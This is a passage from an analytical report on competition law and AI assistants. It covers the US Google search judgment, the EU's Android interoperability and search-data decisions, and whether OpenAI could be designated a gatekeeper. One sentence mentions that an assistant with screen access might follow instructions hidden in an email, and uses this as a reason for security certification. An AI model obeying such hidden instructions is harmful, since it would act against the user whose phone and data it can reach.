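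The opposing worry is that a few large developers could become too powerful to supervise. Colville argues that whoever controls AI agents will influence what news people see, and could also use control over essential services to coerce people politically. This forecast depends partly on whether people give agents that much responsibility.

Developers know far more about their own products than the authorities do. If the publishers' account is right, a federal court with the power to compel evidence needed two years to learn that OpenAI could search its own logs. A regulator with fewer powers would probably learn less. OpenAI may yet refute that account, but it has already taken a great deal of work in this case to establish what data exist.

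Dependence could make this worse. Dorri and Zwick argue that a company that remembers its relationship with a user far better than the user does has power over them, even if it never abuses that power. In one of their examples, a customer disputes a decision, such as a denied loan, and the company cites old conversations that the customer has no comparable record of. People who know that an assistant remembers everything may also censor themselves.

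Governments may find it hard to restrict a product that many people rely on. In its public case against the Times, OpenAI says that over a billion people use its models each week and accuses the newspaper of obstructing the benefits. Judges won't necessarily be more lenient as a result, but an elected official might hesitate to suspend an assistant that voters use for their jobs and medical questions. The more personal context an assistant has, the harder it is to replace at short notice, which makes a threat to shut it down less credible.

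The small number of developers also makes it easier for a government to influence them. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). There may have been good safety reasons for this, and it had nothing to do with user data, but a request was enough to hold back a major product. A government that wanted assistants to avoid a political subject, or to flag people who asked about it, would find that easier if it needed only three companies to cooperate.

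Effective supervision therefore depends heavily on what supervisors are allowed to inspect. Five developers would be easier to supervise than 200 if independent auditors could test each developer's assistant with realistic user histories and publish the results. If the government alone could run these tests, the public would have to trust it not to use the same access for surveillance. Regulators would also need penalties they could realistically impose. Shutting down an assistant would punish its users. Regulators could instead order the developer to stop using personal context for recommendations until it passed an audit, which would leave people's notes and connected accounts in place for everything else.

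## What did the US Google search case order, and does it reach AI assistants?

The court's order covers the deals that put AI assistants on phones and in browsers, but it does little about user context. Google can no longer withhold the Play app store from a phone maker that doesn't install Gemini, or pay a phone maker to leave out ChatGPT. Google also has to share some search data with competitors, including AI developers. But Gemini can still draw on a user's Gmail and search history, and the court didn't order Google to give rival assistants the same access. Both sides have appealed.

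### Why Google lost

The US government sued Google in October 2020, and 49 states eventually took part. After a nine-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in web search and in the text ads that appear with search results, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*.

US law allows a company to hold a monopoly it won with a better product, but Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids it to keep that monopoly by shutting out competitors. Google had contracts with Apple, Mozilla, Samsung, Motorola, Verizon, AT&T and others that made it the default search engine. According to an article from the California Lawyers Association, the judge found these contracts exclusive, either in their wording or in practice.

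Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021, according to the later opinion on remedies in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025). Its advertising revenue that year was over $146 billion, so it paid them about 18 cents for every dollar of ads it sold.

About half of US searches went through the placements these contracts covered. Another 20% went through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default. That left rivals with few good ways to reach users and gave investors little reason to back a new search engine.

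The contracts also kept search data from rivals. In a one-week sample of 3.7 million distinct phrases searched on Google or Bing, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. A company can't learn which results people want for a phrase that nobody searches on its engine. With no serious competitor, Google could raise the price of text ads, and it used the profits to pay for the next round of contracts.

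Mehta attributed only part of Google's success to the contracts. Google already had 80% of searches in 2009, and its share rose to about 89% by 2020. It also had the best search engine, and Microsoft had been slow to adapt to phones. This finding weakened the case for breaking Google up.

### New rules for placement deals

The judge chose the remedies in September 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued its *Final Judgment* (2025) on December 5. Most of the judgment took effect on February 3, 2026, and it lasts six years. It covers phones, tablets and computers in the United States, except those that run Google's ChromeOS.

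The rules on deals apply to Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and Google's generative AI products, including the Gemini app.

| Rule | Example of what Google can't do |
|---|---|
| No tying | Refuse a phone maker the Play Store unless it installs Gemini |
| No exclusive deals | Pay a phone maker to keep ChatGPT off its phones |
| No bundled payments | Pay for the search bar only if Gemini also gets the assistant button |
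| One-year limit | Sign a three-year deal to preinstall Gemini |
| Separate defaults at Apple | Pay for the default in Safari only if Apple also makes Google the default in Siri |

Google can still pay for each placement separately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a phone maker can sell the search bar, the browser and the assistant button, and Google offers $10 per phone only if it gets all three. A rival that wants only the button has to offer about $10, because the phone maker would lose Google's whole payment. If Google has to make separate offers of $6 for the search bar, $3 for the browser and $1 for the button, the rival can win the button for slightly more than $1. Google could respond by raising its offer for the button to $5.

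The one-year limit lets phone makers reconsider if a better assistant appears. This helps a new assistant get onto next year's phones, but helps it less in winning over people who have already used Gemini for a year. They may keep using Gemini even after the phone maker switches, because it has their context.

A phone maker can now install both Gemini and ChatGPT, or license the Play Store without installing either. Google may still deliver Search, Google Assistant and Gemini in one software package, as long as the phone maker can switch off any it hasn't licensed.

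A technical committee of five experts helps the government enforce the judgment. Its members can interview Google's staff and examine Google's source code and algorithms, and Google pays for their work. Outside researchers who want to study how assistants use personal context have no comparable access. But the committee can use its powers only to enforce this judgment and must keep what it learns confidential, so it can't publish a general audit of Gemini.

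### Search data for AI developers

Google must also help "qualified competitors" build better search tools. To qualify, a company has to meet data security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete in or with the search market. It has to requalify every year.

AI developers are eligible and may use the data in an AI product as well as in a traditional search engine. A second opinion, issued with the judgment, names OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble requalifying (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025)).

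| What Google provides | Terms |
|---|---|
| A list of the web pages in its index, with the date it last visited each page and a spam score | Once, at marginal cost |
| Records of what people searched for and how they interacted with the results | At least twice, at marginal cost, with privacy protections |
| Google's own search results, for the competitor to show its users | For five years, at ordinary commercial prices |
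| Text ads to go with search results | For five years, at ordinary commercial prices |

In the first year, a competitor can get Google's results for at most 40% of its own US searches, and the limit then falls. Witnesses testified that a new search engine could learn to answer about 80% of searches fairly quickly, but the other 20% were much harder because they need obscure sources. Mehta wanted rivals to use Google's results for those hard searches while they built something better. Cheap, unlimited results could have encouraged companies to just put a new name on Google's search engine.

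Assistants need search because a model's training data soon go out of date. They look up web pages before answering questions about recent events, which engineers call grounding. An executive testified that OpenAI began building its own search index after problems with the quality of outside providers, according to the full version of the September ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

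The data could help ChatGPT find an obscure page about tenants' rights in Ohio, but ChatGPT couldn't learn from them that Ruth is a tenant, because they consist of web pages and other people's anonymised searches. In the simulation of US desktop search described earlier, giving Bing such data had almost no effect on Google's share. A company with a smaller index than Bing's might benefit more, since extra data usually help less the more a company already has.

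The judge refused to order Google to share results from FastSearch, the search tool it uses to ground its Gemini models. Other companies can buy some of the same information through Google's cloud service, but the Gemini app also gets parts of the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts, that the cloud service doesn't include. So the order makes rivals less dependent on their own search engines but doesn't give their assistants everything Gemini has.

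### Why Google kept Chrome and can still pay for defaults

The government wanted Google to sell Chrome. Under earlier rulings, a court needs clearer evidence that illegal conduct caused a monopoly before it can order a company to sell part of its business. Mehta concluded that the evidence fell short, because Google had also won users with a better product. He also expected a sale to be messy, because Chrome depends on Google for signing in, storing data and detecting dangerous websites. A new owner might have ended up with a much worse browser.

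The sale of Chrome might have done more to break up user context than any of the government's other proposals. A separate owner could have sold another AI company access to the pages people read in Chrome, or offered several companies access on the same terms. But it could also have built its own assistant and kept that access for itself, so a sale wouldn't necessarily have made context easier for other AI companies to get.

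The government also wanted a ban on nearly all of Google's payments for search placement. The judge agreed that a ban could open the market, but he worried about the effect on Google's partners. Apple might keep Google as its default for free because Apple's customers like it. Google would then save tens of billions of dollars and could spend the money extending its lead. If partners chose another search engine, they would probably earn less, which could raise phone prices or hurt small browser companies.

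He left open the possibility of a ban if the other remedies don't restore competition. Finding out whether they do could take years, and Google can keep outbidding smaller companies in the meantime.

Mehta rejected choice screens partly because they had hardly reduced Google's search share in Europe. He also thought courts should avoid redesigning products and pointed out that the case was about Google's contracts with other companies. A screen can still help a small rival, as Firefox's growth on iPhones showed.

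### Generative AI made the remedies broader and milder

No witness at the first trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but chatbots were one of the main subjects at the 2025 remedies hearing. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were using chatbots.

The judge decided that Google shouldn't be able to use its power over search to take over AI. He therefore applied the rules on placement deals to Gemini, even though Gemini was not part of the original violation. Google had offered to accept some restrictions on deals for the Gemini app.

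But the growth of AI also persuaded Mehta to be gentler with Google. Investors had once avoided companies that wanted to compete in search, but were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. He hoped these better-funded rivals could bid for placement themselves, which made a ban on Google's payments for placement seem less urgent.

Gemini was also far behind at the time. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market and Gemini 7% in December 2024. Google estimated in March 2025 that people sent Gemini about 140 million queries a day, compared with 1.2 billion for ChatGPT. These figures supported the judge's view that Google needed room to compete, but they date from a time when most people used assistants to answer questions, not to act for them.

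### Gmail, Chrome and memory

Three parts of the judgment's wording decide how far it reaches into user context.

The first is its definition of a generative AI product. The government proposed a definition broad enough to cover almost any software that uses generative AI. Google objected, and the government's lawyers said they hadn't meant to include functions in Gmail, Photos or Drive that don't retrieve information. The court narrowed the definition to products with a main function of answering questions on many topics using publicly available information (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). The Gemini app fits that definition, but a button in Gmail that drafts a reply probably doesn't.

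The data-sharing order also covers only data from people's use of a search engine. The judgment does not mention email, stored memories or past chats with an assistant. The court refused to make Google share the search data it uses to train Gemini, because there was little evidence that those data gave Gemini an advantage over other chatbots.

The ban on tying covers Gmail, because it applies to the Play Store and "any other Google application". Google can't require Samsung to install Gemini as a condition of installing Gmail. This rule protects Samsung's choice of which apps to install, but it doesn't stop Google from connecting Gmail and Gemini once they are on Ruth's phone.

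| What Google might do | Does the judgment forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Make a phone maker install Gemini to get Gmail | Yes |
| Let Gemini read a user's Gmail | No |
| Refuse a rival assistant access to Gmail | No |
| Put a Gemini button in Chrome | No |
| Use a person's search history to personalise Gemini | No |
| Pay a phone maker for a one-year Gemini default | No |

Other laws could still apply to the actions in the last five rows. ChatGPT can currently connect to Gmail, but this judgment wouldn't stop Google from ending that access.

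The government asked for a ban on "self-preferencing", in which a company favours its own products. The ban would have kept Google from favouring Gemini in Chrome. Mehta refused because self-preferencing wasn't the kind of conduct that had made Google liable. He also noted, in reasoning that ICLE cites, that competitors promote their own AI products in the same way. But he didn't have to decide whether Google may give Gemini better access to a user's email than it gives a rival.

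The judgment also doesn't cover some of Google's advantages on phones. Android's AICore component runs AI models on the phone itself, which is faster and can keep data off the company's servers. At the time of the ruling, it supported only Google's model, Gemini Nano. Another developer could work with phone and chip makers to run its own model, but a phone maker might not want to add a second system. The judgment doesn't require Google to open AICore to other models.

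To get an order about Gmail or AICore, the government would probably have to bring a new case and prove that Google was using them to exclude rivals illegally. The court can modify its judgment, but its refusal to ban self-preferencing suggests it wouldn't extend a case about search contracts to Gmail or AICore.

### Apple, Samsung and the growth of Gemini

Gemini's share of chatbot web traffic more than tripled in the year to mid-2026, after the court had collected its evidence. This growth could mean that Google is winning with a better product or that it is paying for its position in another market, depending partly on its deals with phone makers.

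Google and Samsung signed a revenue-sharing agreement on April 19, 2025, just before the remedies hearing. It covered only the United States and ran until the end of September. Payments depended on each device and each place where a user could reach Google's services, according to PPC Land's *google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*. The court's evidence also included the companies' separate commercial agreement for Gemini, and that agreement mentions the voice commands "Hey Google" and "Hey Gemini" (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia).

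Rivals can get onto phones too, but not always in the best places. Perplexity arranged for Motorola to preinstall its app on new phones, but the app wouldn't be on the home screen and users couldn't open it by voice. If Gemini gets the button and the voice command while Perplexity gets an icon on another screen, Gemini will probably collect information about more users even if both apps are equally good.

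State enforcers argue that without a ban on paying for default placement, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Their argument about search also applies to Gemini, because Google earns billions from search ads and can afford to pay for its assistant's placement long before the assistant makes money.

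Google argues in the search case that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). Apple's decision to base a new version of Siri on Gemini models fits this view, because Apple already offered ChatGPT through Siri and so knew of at least one alternative.

The judgment allows Google to pay Apple to make a Google AI product the default in Siri, but only for a year at a time and without requiring other defaults in return. Apple must also remain free to promote rivals. It is less clear how these rules apply to the Siri agreement, because they cover AI products that Google offers, and Apple is using Google's models to build its own product. A lawyer could still argue that the underlying model counts as a Google product, or that Google gave Apple a cheap licence in return for a default, since the judgment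 treats favourable licensing terms as a form of payment.

Who stores what people tell Siri matters more for user context, but the judgment contains no rule on this. If Apple runs the models on its own servers and keeps the data, Google might gain revenue without learning anything about users. If Google received the data, it could hold context from both major phone systems.

Gemini's growth doesn't settle the argument about payments. Much of the increase was in visits to its website, which a button on a Samsung phone can't easily explain. But Google also promotes Gemini in Chrome and Search, so website visits don't purely reflect quality. An experiment with the assistant button on new Android phones, like the one suggested earlier, would be a better test.

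It is also too early to judge the remedies by this growth. Most of them took effect only in February 2026, partway through the year in which Gemini's share rose. The data sharing takes longer, because Google has up to six months to build the systems for it after the government settles the privacy rules.

### The appeals

Google wants the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the finding that it broke the law. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), Google disputes that it has monopoly power in the markets the judge defined and that its browser contracts were exclusive. Google is also challenging the orders to share data and search results, and the decision to apply the remedies to AI products.

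The government and the states defend the ruling but want the court to reconsider a payment ban. They argue that the judge should first have asked whether a ban was necessary to restore competition, and that he gave too much weight to other considerations. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that they particularly object to letting Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and other partners.

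| Possible result | What would change for assistants |
|---|---|
| Google overturns the whole ruling | The rules on Gemini deals and data sharing would end |
| Google wins only on including AI products | Google could again tie Gemini to its other apps or demand exclusive deals for it |
| The government wins on payments | The trial court might ban some payments, possibly including those for Gemini |
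| The appeals court upholds everything | The current rules would stay until 2032 |

None of these results would give rival assistants a right to read Gmail. A payment ban might still slow the concentration of context, because fewer people would start with Gemini by default. But it could have the effect the judge feared if phone makers kept Gemini as the default without being paid and Google saved the cost of the payments.

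OpenAI, Microsoft, Apple and Samsung have filed briefs as outsiders to the case, as have Allcott and Gentzkow, two of the economists who paid people to try Bing. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court hadn't set a date when the government filed its final brief on October 21, and there appear to be no reports of a hearing or decision as of December 5.

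The two sides are also still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out the remedies. Google says the government and the states are demanding measures that go beyond the judge's order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

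## What must Google open to rival assistants under EU law?

By August 2027, Google must give rival assistants on Android phones in the EU the same access to the phone's software that Gemini has. This access includes what is on the screen, what the microphone picks up and, with some limits, the data other apps keep on the phone. From January 2027, Google must also share anonymised search data with competitors, including some chatbots. Neither order gives rivals the memories Gemini has already built up. Google is challenging both orders in court.

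### The duty to share Android's features

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) can impose duties on Google without a finding that it broke the law, which the US court needed before it could order a remedy. The European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper because of the size and importance of its services, and a fixed list of duties then applies to those services. The Commission designated Google in September 2023 for eight services, including Android, Chrome and Search, and Google has had to comply since March 2024.

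Under the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) of the Act, a gatekeeper that owns a designated operating system must let other companies' products work with the same hardware and software features as its own products, free of charge. The article doesn't list the features, so in January 2026 the Commission opened specification proceedings, which spell out what a gatekeeper has to do. It adopted its decision on 16 July 2026.

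The Commission isn't accusing Google of breaking these rules (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*), so the proceedings couldn't end in a fine. The decision is still binding, and a gatekeeper that fails to comply with the Act risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

Around 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device, according to the European Commission's guide to the decision, *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The Commission argues that many of the Android features most useful to an assistant are available almost exclusively to Gemini, and that rivals can't offer an equally good assistant without them.

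### Reordering dinner

Suppose Ruth's cousin Clara has an Android phone and prefers ChatGPT to Gemini. Clara lives in Lyon, so the decision could help her, though it doesn't help Ruth in Cleveland. While bathing her baby, Clara wants to have her usual Thai dinner delivered. Ordering it through ChatGPT would use all four groups of features in the decision, and the Commission gives a similar example.

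| Group | Features | What the assistant has to do for Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Holding the home button; a wake word the phone always listens for | Respond from across the room while the screen is off |
| Context | Central access to apps' data; context-aware intelligence; live data from sensors | Find out what she usually orders |
| Actions | Structured links to apps; screen automation; control of phone settings | Open the delivery app, choose the dish and fill in the address |
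| Resources | Google's on-device models; the rival's own on-device models; running in the background | Finish the order while Clara does something else |

Gemini can have all of this on Android. Before the decision, Clara would have had to dry her hands, open ChatGPT and tell it what she wanted. It could have suggested a dish but couldn't have opened the delivery app and placed the order. A connector could have done part of the job, but only if the delivery company had built one.

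The decision gives rival assistants two ways to act in an app. With structured integration, the app offers a list of actions, such as "send a message" or "schedule a meeting", much as an MCP server does. If the delivery app offers no action for reordering, the assistant can use screen automation, opening the app in a separate virtual window and operating it as a person would while Clara uses the phone for something else.

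Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, describes Gemini's work on Android as a four-stage loop in which a gap in a rival's access at any stage would make fair competition unrealistic. For example, an assistant that succeeded 90% of the time at each stage would complete only about 66% of orders (0.9⁴).

The resource features matter most when an assistant has to respond quickly or work offline. Rivals get the same performance from the Gemini Nano models already on the phone as Google's services do. They can also run their own models under the same conditions as Google's, which the US judgment doesn't require.

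### Three ways to learn about the user

The first context feature is central access to data that apps store on the phone. Android's AppSearch lets Google's services search many apps' data in one place instead of asking each app separately. A rival could use the same kind of access to find Clara's last Thai order, a note about her partner's peanut allergy and a calendar entry showing he is away. Searching on the phone is faster than sending requests to several companies' servers, and it works without an internet connection.

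This access covers only data that the app stores on the phone, so ten years of email on Google's servers may be out of reach if the phone keeps only recent messages. Clara and the company behind the app must also both agree to share the data. A delivery company that wants people to use its own assistant could refuse, as Amazon tried to do with Perplexity. The rival might still get the information by using screen automation to open the app.

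The second feature, context-aware intelligence, lets an assistant offer help before the user asks. Google's version, Magic Cue, can find Clara's flight number in her email and suggest it as a reply when her partner texts to ask for it. To do the same, a rival needs access to the contents of the screen and signals such as location, enough processing power to interpret them, and somewhere to display the suggestion. The decision covers all three because an assistant that could read the message but not show anything in the chat would be much less useful.

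This feature may matter most for the concentration of user context. An assistant that follows the screen can learn from everything people do on the phone, while a chatbot learns mainly from what they choose to tell it. If Gemini alone had this access, it would learn about Clara even on days when she asked ChatGPT all her questions.

The third feature is ambient data, a continuous stream from the phone's microphone, camera, screen and speakers. An assistant could use it to recognise an object in front of the camera or guide Clara through a form as she fills it in. Rivals get the stream in real time, under the same rules on consent and awareness as Google. The stream can include people who have not consented, such as a friend talking in Clara's kitchen.

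The decision also requires Google to make Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone available to rivals through Android's integration channels. This goes further than the US judgment, which doesn't give rival assistants any right to work with Gmail. But the requirement applies to apps on an Android phone, so it doesn't necessarily give ChatGPT the same access when Clara uses it on her laptop.

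None of the 11 features gives rivals access to what Gemini has already concluded about Clara. Gemini's notes on her, her past chats with it and her search history stay with Google, unless she moves them using the Act's separate right to data portability. But a new assistant with access to her phone can see her recent orders and messages without having to ask about them. If most of the value of context comes from recent activity, as some of the personalisation studies suggest, a rival could catch up fairly quickly.

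### Consent, certification and deadlines

Clara decides which assistants to install and which features each one may use. Google can't charge developers for access, add needlessly awkward settings or limit a feature to the phone's default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must make that function available to rivals at the same time as to its own services.

Google may require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards for five of the features: central access to apps' data, context-aware intelligence, structured integration, screen automation and control of phone settings. Ambient data isn't on the list, even though a live microphone is one of the most intrusive things an assistant can use. This may be because Android apps can already ask for permission to use the microphone and camera.

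| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Google publishes draft certification terms for consultation |
| 1 May 2027 | Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications, with a decision on each within four weeks |
| 1 August 2027 | Latest date for the features, which should arrive in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Latest date for letting several assistants listen for their own wake words at once |

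The last item matters for people who use more than one assistant. From August 2027, Clara can call ChatGPT by voice. She may have to wait another year before she can call Claude about work and ChatGPT about dinner without changing a setting.

Phone makers can still choose which assistants to preinstall and can sell the default position, so the decision can make a rival as capable as Gemini without getting anyone to try it. In the search experiment, many people stayed with Google because they had never used Bing. People could stay with Gemini for the same reason, even if a rival had full access to Android.

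### What changed between April and July

The Commission published a draft for comment in April 2026. The draft had 13 features, and the final decision has 11 by the Commission's count or 12 by Wolters Kluwer's. The cut is smaller than these counts suggest, because the Commission now describes one of the dropped headings, proactive suggestions, as part of context-aware intelligence.

The certification system is a more important change. Google can certify rivals itself or approve an outside body to do it. It can also revoke a certificate and appoint the body that hears appeals. The criteria include being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is much harder to check than whether an app has permission to read a file. Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a consistent body of evidence that the assistant could seriously harm users, but the decision doesn't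 make clear how strong that evidence must be.

The Commission took a stricter line with Apple in March 2025, when it decided how other companies' devices should connect to iPhones and concluded that a gatekeeper can't have discretion over which companies benefit from interoperability. *Keeping the Gate* calls the new approach a blatant contradiction and suggests that the Commission sees assistants as riskier than other companies' devices.

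It would be sensible to check rival assistants because one with access to the screen and apps might read someone's bank messages and follow instructions hidden in an email, which a pair of headphones can't do. But Google would be judging its own competitors. One safeguard would be to put Gemini through the same tests with the same outside certifier and publish the results. If Gemini failed a test, Google would find it hard to justify requiring ChatGPT to pass it.

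The final decision also makes Google's compliance harder for outsiders to follow. The draft required Google to prepare public versions of five kinds of progress report. The final decision automatically requires a public version of only one, a final report on each feature, and of the others only if the Commission asks. Rivals will have less warning if a feature is late or works badly.

The Commission also removed several requirements for Google to provide specific application programming interfaces (APIs), which are documented ways for one program to use another. Instead, it now often requires Google to let rivals achieve the same results as Gemini. An outside developer can test whether an API exists and works as documented, but checking for the same results takes more time and expertise because it means comparing a rival with Gemini on many tasks.

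The new wording has the advantage that a duty to provide equally effective access should cover speed, whereas Google could provide every API on a list and still make them slow. But the Commission needs numbers to enforce this duty. Without them, someone will have to decide whether access is equal if Gemini responds to its wake word in half a second and ChatGPT takes two seconds. In the Apple case, the Commission set specific figures for the speed and delay of one wireless feature. The April draft had no comparable figures for wake words, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none*, perhaps because AI performance is harder to specify.

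### Search data for chatbots

The Commission adopted a second decision the same day, under Article 6(11) of the Act. The decision requires Google to share anonymised data from its search engine with competing search engines on fair terms from January 2027. Chatbots that can search the web are also eligible, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

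Competitors get the same data that Google collects to improve its own search results, except for what anonymisation removes. They receive daily records for five years at prices based on cost, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026). The US judgment guarantees such data only twice. The EU records also include a rough location, based on statistical regions that usually have 150,000 to 800,000 people.

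Much of the argument is about rare searches. These are the most useful to a competitor, because it probably hasn't seen them before, but they are also the most likely to identify someone. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* argues that a rare search doesn't always identify someone. Only one person may ever have searched for a particular noise in a certain model of dishwasher, but that search reveals almost nothing about who they are. A search for a person's full name and a disease could reveal a lot, even if ten people typed it.

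Google tried and failed to remove more than 90% of unique searches from the data. The Commission's method instead uses several layers of anonymisation, developed with privacy experts. Google may also check whether giving the data to a particular company would create serious security or privacy risks. The Commission can change the method, including in response to an independent evaluation.

Like the data in the US order, these records could improve ChatGPT's search results but wouldn't give it any information about Clara, so they do little to reduce the concentration of user context.

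### Google's objections and the court challenge

Google challenged both decisions at the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, on 28 September 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals* (2026). Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director of competition, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android" and expose people's private searches without enough anonymisation. Google also argues that Android is already open and that people don't know about or consent to the sharing of their searches, Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reports.

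The claim that Android is already open is true of installing apps, since anyone can download ChatGPT, but it is much less convincing for wake words and screen automation, which the Commission found were reserved for Google's services. The security concern deserves more weight than this claim. Apple (2026) made similar objections to the April draft, warning of accidental audio recordings, risks from access to data and apps, and conflicts with EU cybersecurity rules. Apple has its own interest in the matter, because the same article of the Act applies to the iPhone.

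The Commission replies that both decisions have strong safeguards. On Android, these include user consent and the certification of assistants for the five sensitive features. EU privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply.

That reply is stronger for Android than for search. Clara can refuse to let an assistant see her screen, but her past searches are protected only if the anonymisation works. If it fails, no one can recall the data from every company that has copied it. DuckDuckGo, which could benefit from the data, considers the anonymisation method robust and told Reuters that Google would gain only time from an appeal.

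Google has also asked the court to suspend the search-data order while the case continues, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). A Google spokesperson cited the risk of serious harm to users' privacy. No ruling on the request appears to have been reported as of December 5. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend an EU decision, so Google will have to start sharing the data in January unless the court intervenes.

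### Equal access means more copies of intimate data

Opening Android helps rivals, but it also means more companies may hold very personal information. If Clara gives three assistants the same access to her phone, the 2% yearly breach risk invented for the earlier example rises to about 6%. Each of the three could also hold information about nearly all of Clara's life, unlike the four companies in that example, which each held a different part of Ruth's.

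Replacing Gemini with ChatGPT doesn't create the same problem, because one company still does most of the monitoring. The decision also makes it easier for Clara to choose a more private assistant that processes her data on the phone. Her extra risk depends mainly on how many assistants she connects and how much each one stores. For regulators, the risk also depends on how many developers they have to supervise.

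Strict certification would reduce that risk but could shut out small companies. OpenAI can afford a team to prove that ChatGPT resists attacks, while a start-up with ten employees may struggle to do so. The system is meant to stop Google from dominating assistants on Android, but it could leave the market to Google and the two or three rivals that can pass the tests.

### Assistants that no designation covers

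In their paper on AI agents for the think tank CERRE, Bostoen and Krämer distinguish two risks. Companies that control phones and apps can shut out assistants by denying them access. An assistant that many people rely on can also shut out other businesses, for example by never suggesting a delivery company that refuses to pay a commission. The July decision deals only with the first risk.

If opening Android to rival assistants succeeds, it could make other businesses more dependent on those assistants. For example, if ChatGPT got full access to Android and became the main way people in France order food, restaurants and delivery companies would depend on OpenAI. No gatekeeper duty would stop OpenAI from favouring its own services, because Google's designation doesn't cover ChatGPT and the Commission hasn't designated OpenAI.

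The Act has no separate category for AI services. ICLE notes that the Commission can designate an AI provider only if its service fits an existing category, such as search engines, browsers or virtual assistants. Lawyers disagree about whether reading these categories broadly is enough or the EU needs to change the law.

ChatGPT seems to fit at least one of the Act's categories. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests, tasks or questions and provides access to other services or controls connected devices. An assistant that orders dinner fits this definition better than one that only answers questions. The Commission also treats chatbots with search functions as search engines when they receive Google's data, so it would be awkward to argue that they can't be search engines when the Act's duties are applied.

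It is less clear whether OpenAI meets the size tests. A company normally has to be worth at least €75 billion or have an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion. Its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. OpenAI is worth far more than €75 billion, and ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million EU users. But ChatGPT may not have had enough users three years ago, and only developers who make their software available through a virtual assistant count as its business users. The Commission can also designate a company that misses these thresholds, after a market investigation.

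A gatekeeper designation would give OpenAI some of the duties that Google has now. In many cases, OpenAI would need people's consent to combine their personal data across its services. It would also have to rank other companies' services fairly against its own and let outsiders work with ChatGPT on equal terms. Like ChatGPT, Gemini is not a designated service, so Google's current duties apply to Android and Search rather than directly to Gemini.

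As of 5 December, no assistant appears to have been designated under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission designated ChatGPT's search function as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, but it did so under the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). That law's duties on audits and researchers' access to data could improve outside oversight, but they don't require OpenAI to open ChatGPT to competitors.

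### Too slow or too broad?

The Commission has to review the Act every three years. In its first review, published on 28 April 2026, it concluded that the law was "fit for purpose" and didn't need to change. It plans to look more closely at how AI and cloud services fit the existing rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that many participants in the review had wanted the duties to cover AI and cloud computing explicitly.

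Critics who find the Act too slow can cite its timeline. Google has had a general duty to open Android since March 2024, but rivals may not get these features until August 2027, almost three and a half years later. The market can change quickly in that time, as Claude's share of chatbot web traffic grew fivefold in one year. If the most valuable context comes from observing how someone uses their phone all day, Gemini could gather it for the whole period while its rivals wait for access.

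The Commission could act sooner under ordinary competition law, as it threatened to do over WhatsApp. But it would have to build a case about particular conduct, whereas the DMA lets it set rules for 11 features without proving that each restriction harms competition. The specification proceedings took less than six months. Most of the delay came before they started and in the year Google now has to comply.

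The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) argues that the draft measures were too broad. It says they would discourage innovation across Android, could make the phones worse to use and would regulate Google like a public utility. The concern about innovation is plausible, because Google gains less from inventing a feature if every rival gets it free on the same day. But better Android phones would still help Google sell more services, and rivals would have more reason to invent features of their own.

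Google might also respond by releasing fewer features in Europe. It hadn't brought Personal Intelligence to the European Economic Area by September 2026, although privacy law could equally be the reason. If Google also held back Magic Cue's successors, Clara's assistants would be more equal to one another than Ruth's, but less capable. A good early test will be whether Android 18's features reach Lyon at the same time as Cleveland.

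## Can users move their context, or hold it themselves?

Users can copy much of what an assistant has noted about them into a rival product within minutes, but no one appears to have measured how much of the benefit they keep. EU law gives people a right to move data they provided and data a company observed, but generally not what the company inferred. Keeping context in a store that the user controls would give users more control, but most such stores are still proposals, and developers would decide how their assistants use them.

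### What the law lets people take

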